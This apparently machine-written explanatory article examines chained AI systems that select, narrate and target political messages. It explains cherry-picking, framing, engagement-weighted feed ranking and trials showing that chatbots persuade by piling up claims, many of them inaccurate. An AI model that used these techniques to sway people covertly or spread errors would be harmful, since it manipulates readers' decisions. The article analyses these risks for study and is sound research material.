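# Chains of AI systems that select, narrate and target information, and the risk of automated manipulation

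## What a chain of selecting, narrating and targeting systems is

A chain of selecting, narrating and targeting systems is a sequence of two or more AI systems, each working on the output of the one before, that together determine what information reaches a person and in what form. One system, or stage, picks items from a pool of news articles, research findings or social media posts. Another, usually a large language model (an AI system trained to produce text), turns those items into a summary, a story, an argument or one side of a conversation. A third determines who receives the result and when. A chain can carry health advice or local news as readily as propaganda. The worry about manipulation arises because a chain can send a different message to every member of a large audience without anyone having to read the messages first.

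The selecting stage narrows a set of candidate items, and the narrating stage turns the remaining items into a finished text. The targeting stage takes one or more versions of that text and a profile of each possible recipient (the stated or inferred facts about that person), then decides who receives which version and at what hour. Real systems do not always follow this order. If the operator wants different texts for different people, the narrating stage also needs some profile information. Changing a message's content to fit its recipient is called personalisation, whereas targeting only chooses the recipient.

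The stages can have different owners. In *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run influence campaigns, the campaign's operators publish posts on a simulated platform, but the platform's feed determines which posts the simulated citizens see. Such a campaign does its own selecting and narrating but depends on somebody else's software for much of the targeting.

### A levy, ten findings and two residents

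In a hypothetical example of the handovers, a city is about to vote on a levy to pay for public transport. Its independent budget office has published ten findings, all true.

| In favour | Against |
|---|---|
| F1. Cross-town bus trips would take 37 minutes on average, down from 48. | A1. The average household would pay $140 a year. |
| F2. Six bus routes would run all night. | A2. Poorer households would pay a larger share of their income than richer ones. |
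| F3. Car traffic on the ring road would fall by 6%. | A3. The city's last two transport projects ran 30% and 45% over budget. |
| F4. The air at three roadside schools would meet the national pollution limit. | A4. Construction would close a lane of the main shopping street for two years. |
| F5. The national government would match every dollar the city raised. | A5. The four outer districts would get no new route for five years. |

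A group campaigning for the levy sets up a chain and gives it one instruction, to raise the yes vote. The selecting system ranks the ten findings by how much each is likely to help and passes on the top four, F1, F2, F3 and F5. All four favour the levy. If the system had picked four findings at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 42. The narrating system uses the four findings to write two short texts. One uses F1 and F2 and is about getting home after a late shift. The other uses F3 and F5 and is about clearer roads and national money that the city would otherwise lose.

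The targeting system then goes through its profiles. Ines cleans offices at night, earns little and has no car. She gets the text about late shifts as she waits for a bus at half past six in the morning. Walter owns a hardware shop on the main shopping street and drives to work. He gets the text about roads and national money on Sunday evening.

Neither text contains a false statement, but Ines does not learn that households like hers would pay a larger share of their income, and Walter does not learn that the city would dig up the street outside his shop. The selecting system had finding A4 but no information about Walter, and the targeting system had Walter's profile but not A4. Because no system in the chain had both, none could have detected that the finding most relevant to Walter was missing from his message.

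### Chatbots, newsrooms and Cambridge Analytica

A resident who asks a single chatbot about the levy also gets a selection and a narrative, both from one model in one reply. But that resident, unlike Ines and Walter, started the conversation, and can ask what the opponents say. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes the dangers specific to conversation. A model can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long exchange it can influence a person in steps too small to notice. A chain has the same dangers if its narrating stage talks with people instead of sending them finished texts.

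At a newspaper, editors also select the stories, reporters narrate them, and a circulation department distributes them. But people handle each handoff, so a reporter who receives only the four favourable findings can ask the editor where the others went. Ines and Walter would also read the same article in a printed edition, so either could point out to the other what it had left out. If they received separate private messages, they might never find out that their accounts differed.

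Political microtargeting in the 2010s replaced the shared article with different messages for different people, but people still connected the stages of the chain. Its best-known practitioner was Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it, and advertised an ability to match political messages to personality. It is doubtful that this changed many votes. The UK's data protection regulator, which seized the firm's servers, reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were largely standard and that some of the firm's own staff had been sceptical of them. Later experiments also give indirect grounds for doubt. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a very large British study in which tailoring a chatbot's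 answers to people's attitudes and demographics made the answers only slightly more persuasive, while including more facts made them considerably more so. That study tested conversations with language models, not the firm's advertisements, so it bears on the theory behind Cambridge Analytica more than on what the firm achieved.

### Harari's chains without people

A central argument of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, is that information can now pass between machines without a person in between. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, Harari argues that before computers, people were essential links in every chain of communication, whether it ran through speech, letters or documents, but that computers can form networks without them. A holy book, for example, needed people to write commentary on it. In the version of the argument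 in Pedro Doria's wiki, under *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, one program can now write a message, a second can sort it, a third can answer it and a fourth can act on the answer.

Harari's examples differ in how much of the chain is automated. Currency trading is close to fully automated, since by the book's figure computers make more than 90 per cent of the trades. The main political example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where the platform's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya minority because outrage kept users engaged. In that case people still did the narrating by writing the posts, and the software chose which ones to spread.

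Language models can now fill that role. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran small models on ordinary hardware and produced coherent political messages in the voice of an invented persona. Software rather than human raters judged the output. The two main findings describe how the models behave and don't show whether readers would believe the messages. Some documented campaigns already combine several of the stages.

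Barcelona City Council's review of *Nexus* objects that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it does not have, since AI depends on goals that people set. The objection is correct for the levy chain but changes little, because a human goal can still lead to results that no human chose. The campaigners set the goal, and the software dropped the five unfavourable findings though nobody told it to. Harari makes a similar point about social media in an interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. The companies wanted more engagement, meaning clicks, replies and viewing time, and their algorithms delivered it by spreading hatred, fear and greed, which nobody had requested.

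### When true statements manipulate

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, which differ in method. Rational persuasion changes beliefs, preferences or behaviour by offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's capacity to decide. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Simon uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The wider sense is more useful for interpreting experiments, because a shift in opinion looks the same whichever method produced it.

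Many philosophers add that a manipulator must act intentionally and covertly. A chain fits that description poorly because its stages may have no intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition for AI outputs that depends instead on a text's likely effect on the reader's decision-making, so it can cover a message that nobody planned.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat personalisation, or fitting a message to its reader, as fairly innocent. They rank it lowest in risk of six mechanisms of persuasion, and rank deception and strategies such as gaslighting highest. Their example is a campaign to get people to switch from cars to trains. It can stress speed to travellers in a hurry and the smaller carbon footprint to those who care about the climate, giving each a real reason to switch. But they warn that personalisation can make a manipulative technique work better, as when a system sends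 frightening messages to somebody prone to anxiety.

Ines's text about night buses looks just like the train example, except that it leaves out finding A2. In the same ranking, leaving out relevant information, or cherry-picking, is one way to alter a person's choice environment, a mechanism of intermediate risk. It directs attention to what is on the page and away from facts that may matter more. Walter would probably care more about two years of roadworks outside his shop than about a 6% fall in traffic on the ring road, but he can't compare the two from the message he receives.

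Every short text leaves out most of the evidence, so omission alone doesn't make a text manipulative. It seems to matter whether the missing finding would have changed this particular reader's mind, and whether the text passes for a full account. A reader can tell from the heading "Vote yes" on a leaflet that another side exists, but not from the heading "What the levy means for you" above the same findings.

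Wording can have a similar effect even when nothing is left out. Patients judge a treatment differently when told its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, though the data are identical. A narrating system that had to include finding A1 could report $140 a year as 38 cents a day.

In practice the two kinds of persuasion mix. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body. They distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome, and either can occur without the other. Honest advice to cook a child a nutritious meal can harm the child if they have an allergy that nobody knows about. Walter may vote for the levy, see his trade improve after the roadworks, and still have a fair complaint about how the campaign won his vote.

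Much persuasion is welcome. People sign up for educational coaching and weight-management programmes because they want to be pushed, and Simon mentions helping smokers to quit and drawing people away from harmful conspiracy theories. A health service could use a chain to select relevant guidance for a patient with diabetes, put it in plain words and send it when a prescription runs low. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a pipeline in which some AI agents write replies to political content and others, modelled on real users' posts, score the drafts. The researchers kept it offline and posted nothing. A local news service could run the levy findings through the same three stages and send Walter both A4 and F3.

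### How trials measure influence

Evidence that a message changes minds comes mostly from randomised trials. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 residents and randomly assign 500 to read the campaign's text and 500, the control group, to read something unrelated. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their later answers larger than chance would produce is the effect of the text. The size of that effect depends on what the control group reads, because a text that easily changes more minds than an unrelated article may still change no more than an ordinary leaflet.

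Suppose support for the levy, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 50 in the control group and 54 among those who read the text. The effect is 4 points. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much individual answers vary. With an SD of 25, the effect is 4/25, or 0.16 SD. If answers to a question varied less and the SD was 10, the same 4 points would be 0.4 SD. Because of chance, the estimate also has a margin of error. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 7.

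Effects on behaviour are measured as a difference in shares. If 46% of the control group and 48% of the readers vote yes, the effect is 2 percentage points. This effect can easily be smaller than the movement on the scale, since somebody who goes from 20 to 30 still votes no.

In the British study that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes ended up around 10 points from the control group's on a 0–100 scale. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message, depending on the model, so if a conversation moves people 10 points, a static message moves them about 7. The researchers paid participants to talk to a chatbot, which means the result describes people who have already given it their attention.

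Preregistration guards against a different error, selective reporting. Researchers who preregister a trial publish their main outcome and method of analysis before they collect the data. Otherwise, they could measure twenty outcomes and report only one that changed. Even if the text had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent outcomes would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

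None of these numbers measures whether the persuasion was rational or manipulative, but a trial can help tell them apart by adding a third group that reads all ten findings. If the campaign's text raises support by 4 points and the full list doesn't change it, the campaign's gain depended on the findings it left out.

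## Selecting: how a model decides which information goes forward

In the levy example, the campaign's selecting system ranked only ten findings. The software behind a social media feed ranks thousands of posts when somebody opens the app, but the steps are much the same. The software gathers candidate posts, scores each one for the user, sorts them by score, drops everything below a cutoff and passes on the rest. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow these steps in some detail.

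### From a few thousand posts to 35

According to the technical description that X (2026) released with its code, two systems find candidate posts. One holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other searches everybody else's posts. It converts the user's history of likes, replies and other reactions into a list of numbers, converts each post into another list, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

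A neural network of the type used in language models next estimates how likely this user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. It assesses each post separately, so it can't detect when the four best-scoring posts about a levy all argue for the same side. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 code, reports that later steps add some variety by reducing the scores of repeated posts by one author, multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and penalising posts that closely resemble each other. Even after these adjustments, a feed can still contain ten different authors making ten different arguments for the levy.

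By the same reading, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and displays 35. The extra 15 can replace posts that a final check removes, for instance as spam. The cutoff at 50 can make a small difference in score decisive, since a post in 51st place doesn't appear in that feed even if it scored almost the same as the one in 50th.

### What the weights reward

At the centre of the process is a weighted sum:

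Score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(copying the link) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, and each w is a weight the company sets. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in the August code as 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

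These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not reactions that have already happened, so they don't mean that one copied link gives a post as much reach as 40 likes. People copy links far less often than they tap "like", and a rare reaction needs a large weight to have much effect on the score.

Suppose two posts about the levy are candidates for a place in Walter's feed. One is the budget office's summary of all ten findings, and the other calls the levy's supporters thieves. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

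| Reaction | Weight | Budget office post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.11** | **0.29** |

The angry post ranks above the budget office's because Walter is more likely to reply to it, although he is half as likely to like it. If X swapped the weights for likes and replies and nothing else changed, the budget office's post would rank first, with a score of 0.43 to 0.25.

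In the same blogger's account, some weights are negative, and the weight for reporting a post is −234. A one-in-a-thousand chance that Walter would report the angry post would lower its score by 0.234 to about 0.06, well below the budget office's score. So a company that optimises for engagement still has a lot of room to decide which kind of engagement counts. The formula has no term for whether a post is true or whether it would help Walter understand the levy better.

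X often revises the weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, examines the formula Twitter published in 2023, in which a reply counted 54 times as much as a like. By August 2026 the ratio was 10. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, user Mick's reading of the code from December, the weight for a like has since risen to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" has grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which would cancel the points for predicted replies, but could not confirm that X had switched this on.

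### Summaries select by leaving things out

A language model also selects information when it summarises, but it has no published ranking weights. An AI assistant that answers a question about the news typically searches for articles, reads a handful and writes a few sentences, and information can be lost at each step. A resident who asks for three sentences on the levy may get four of the ten findings, and which four depends on the model's training and how they worded the question. Someone who scrolls far enough down a feed may still come across a low-ranked post, but someone reading a summary can't find what it left out by reading further.

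The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of such answers. In 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* puts the sample at 2,709 answers. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, which EBU and BBC define as one that could materially mislead the user, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

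Neither figure measures how often the assistants left information out. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, and about 20% of the answers had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. The criterion closest to omission is context, but an answer can fail it by leaving out background without favouring anybody. The audit gives good evidence that assistants often mishandled news in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether their omissions leaned in any direction. To test for that, researchers would need to give a model a known set of findings, such as the ten on the levy, and count how often each one reached the summary over many runs.

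The sourcing failures still matter for selection, because readers need a summary's sources to find out what it left out. EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25% of any other assistant's. This gap suggests that much of the problem came from how one product handled its sources rather than from summarising itself. The companies have since replaced the tested versions, so the percentages only describe the assistants as they were in 2025. At the time, 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants for it, and 15% of those under 25 did, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

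### How far four true findings can move a reader

One-sided selection can sway a resident's beliefs even when every statement is accurate. Suppose a resident starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the levy is worth its cost, and each of the ten findings is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the conclusion it supports is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each favourable finding then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5.

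A resident who reads all ten multiplies five times and divides five times:

1.5⁵ ÷ 1.5⁵ = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and belief stays at 50%.

A resident who reads only the campaign's four favourable findings, and takes them at face value, multiplies four times:

1.5⁴ = 5.06, so belief rises to 5.06 ÷ (5.06 + 1) = 84%.

If the levy's opponents sent out four unfavourable findings, their trusting readers' belief would drop to 16%. Two people who started with the same view and read nothing false would end up 67 points apart. A summary can look much more balanced and still mislead. Three favourable findings and one unfavourable give odds of 1.5² = 2.25, which raises belief to 69%.

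The trusting reader mistakenly treats a filtered set of findings as a random one. The answer of 84% would be correct if somebody had drawn four findings at random and all four happened to favour the levy.

Now take a reader who knows that the budget office published ten findings, and that the campaign always shows four favourable ones if at least four exist. For this reader the message carries only one piece of news, that at least four of the ten were favourable. How much is that worth? A ratio of 1.5 fits a 60% chance that any given finding is favourable if the levy is worth its cost, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The chance of at least four favourable findings out of ten is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one, two or three:

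- If the levy is worth its cost: 1 − (0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 + 0.0425) = 0.945
- If it isn't: 1 − (0.0060 + 0.0403 + 0.1209 + 0.2150) = 0.618

Four favourable findings were therefore likely to turn up either way. The odds become 0.945 ÷ 0.618 = 1.53, and the reader's belief moves to 60.5%, well below 84% but still above 50%. Knowing the filter's rule keeps this reader from overreacting, but it doesn't reveal the five findings on the other side.

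The calculation treats the findings as independent, but F1 and F2 both describe better bus services, so the second should probably move a reader less than the first did. The sceptical reader also needs to know the filter's rule and how many findings it started with, and Ines and Walter know neither.

### What changes when researchers rerank a feed

Real users have more to go on than four findings, including friends, other news sources and settled opinions, so only experiments can show how far selection moves them. Published code can't show this. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models, which the company could not share without violating users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside could work out why a particular tweet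 had reached a particular person. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar complaints about a release in January 2026. X added the weights in August, but weights alone don't show how a feed affects its readers.

It is fairly well established, at least for Twitter, that engagement ranking favors angry and politically hostile tweets. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users rated the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24 SD). Among political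 tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about twenty tweets per person to rerank, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

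A later study supports the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and then examined their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. The researchers think this happens because people react to what offends them and the software treats the reaction as interest. That explanation is consistent with a formula that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like.

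Both studies describe what the feed contains. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the feed itself to test whether it changes attitudes. They recruited 1,256 American X users in summer 2024, during the presidential campaign, and had them install a browser extension that reordered posts as the page loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight markers of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The extension made no changes for the first three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

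Pushing the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) on a thermometer from 0 to 100. Adding such posts cooled those feelings by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The shifts are still small on a 100-degree scale, and the trial did not test whether they would last. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so people can respond to selection without being aware of it.

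The extension had no significant effect on how much people used X or reposted. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This complicates the common explanation that platforms spread hostility because it attracts engagement. Platforms may spread some hostile posts because they favour political posts in general.

Piccardi and colleagues built their own ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023; 4,965 people finished. Three-quarters had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had been on the chronological one, so the trial could measure the effect of turning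 the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning the algorithm on moved political views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of policy priorities and opinions on current events. Users who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change. Turning the algorithm off changed none of the political outcomes, although that part of the trial had about three times as many participants.

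The content of the feeds makes the direction of the shift plausible. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also contained 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal ones. The shift seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

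In a much-cited trial during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They reported in 2023 that these people used the platforms less and saw different political content, but that their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The trial only tested turning the algorithm off, and on X, turning it off had no effect either, so the finding may not support the common conclusion that feed algorithms have little political influence.

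Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Even on a chronological feed, those users would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than users who had never switched. Trials in which people leave Facebook altogether fit this explanation, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow, and one such trial in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

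The explanation isn't proven. Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed people used during the trial, but not the one they had used before it. The 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed had opted out of X's default, and they may already have been easier to influence. The results held after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in personality. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, its users and the amount of politics on it, so the Meta result may still be correct for Meta's platforms.

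## Narrating: how a model turns information into persuasive text

The levy campaign's narrating system receives findings from the selecting system, an instruction to raise the yes vote, and sometimes a profile of the reader. It can also draw on what its language model learned in training, so it can add claims that were not in the selecting system's input, including false ones.

A model can present even a single finding in many ways. According to F1, the average cross-town bus trip takes 37 minutes instead of 48. The model can describe that as 23% shorter, or as a saving of eight hours a month for someone who takes the bus to and from work on 22 days. It can open with the figure, mention it after the night buses, or leave it out and tell a story about a cleaner who gets home in time for breakfast with her daughter. It can write one sentence or six hundred words. If the reader can reply, the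 model can ask what they dislike about the buses and base its next message on the answer.

Most of the useful evidence on how much such choices matter dates from 2025 and 2026.

### From parity to a lead over campaign advertisements

Earlier trials suggested that models wrote about as persuasively as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that had tested both, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between the studies, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither the choice of model nor the use of conversation had a statistically significant effect by itself, but the analysis had only 12 comparisons and could easily have missed a real effect.

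Newer models have done better against real campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a short campaign video arguing that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that took the same side. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by an average of 20.3. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points. The matching video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points.

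In the second experiment, run in November 2025, newer models argued against the view each participant already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues.

In the comparison with advertisements, the chatbots could use more words. They typed a median of 614 words in the first experiment, whereas a speaker has time for perhaps 75 to 150 words in a 30- to 60-second video. A campaign deciding where to spend its money may not care why the chatbots were more persuasive, but the result doesn't establish that a model writes a better 100-word script than a person does.

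### Dialogue, size and later training

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the large British study that Simon describes, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of persuasion. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in total. In the treatment groups, the researchers told the model to argue for one side of one of 707 issues, using a strategy they picked at random.

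Conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Part of this advantage may come from longer exposure rather than the exchange itself, since conversations lasted nine minutes on average and the message takes about one minute to read. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added only about 1.6 points. Later training, in which a company turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

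Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the participant received the highest-scoring one. In effect, this adds a selecting step to the narrating stage, where the system selects among drafts instead of findings.

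The method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It made an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, so an operator doesn't need a leading company's best model or its consent. The companies' finished models gained much less, 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter. Giving a model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

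### The number of claims

The most effective strategy was supplying facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political campaigners regard highly did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and personal experience.

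Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all the conditions they tested. They did not assign the number of claims directly, so the association could partly reflect something else that fact-heavy conversations have in common.

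*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later trial by several of the same researchers, gives more direct evidence. They ran 18,978 text conversations without telling participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included canvassers, who approach strangers to raise money or support, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the models to supply information.

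| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the model that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the model still led by 4.1 points.

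The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the model to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the model had produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds.

The restriction also cut the model's checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, models had no significant advantage over people.

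This is good evidence that volume matters, though the restriction changed several things at once. Participants rated the restricted model's arguments as weaker and reported learning less, each by about 12 points out of 100. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, it is unclear which had the larger effect.

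People evidently discount what they read. The trusting reader's odds rose by a factor of 1.5 with each favourable finding about the levy, so twelve such findings would leave that reader 99% convinced. The restricted model made about twelve claims but moved people by roughly ten points, and another 25 claims added only four more.

Chen and colleagues, an independent team, got mixed results when they reused the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments word for word. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. It had no overall benefit across the models. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts, but conversations in which the model suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, did. GPT-5 made many such suggestions under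 the plain prompt, which may be why it did so well without the extra facts.

The strategy analysis was exploratory, and a model may suggest action mainly to people who already seem to agree. But the drop for GPT-5 came from a randomised comparison, so adding more facts does not reliably make every model more persuasive. Information density seems to explain a fast model's advantage over a slow human better than it explains one current model's advantage over another.

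### The cost in accuracy

The models tended to be less accurate when they made more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims from the *Levers* experiments, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the March 2025 GPT-4o was only 62% accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also dropped under the information prompt, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

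The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation they had tested. Such a system would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims don't appear to make the text more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to come from demanding more facts than the model can get right. An operator could therefore send out thousands of false statements without ever asking the model to lie.

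Readers have difficulty detecting inaccurate claims. In the trial against experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet explain why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing the claims. If so, the method comes closer to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, because it exploits a mental shortcut. In all three cases, an observer who read only the transcript would see someone offering evidence.

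The models in the *Levers* experiments chose their own facts, whereas the levy campaign's selecting system passes on only four. If the operator tells the narrating system to include as many facts as possible, it will probably draw on its training for more. The text would then contain both the selecting system's bias and the narrating system's errors.

### Signatures and donations

Campaigners usually want people to act, and the text that changes the most opinions may not be the one that moves the most people to do so. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email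 address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

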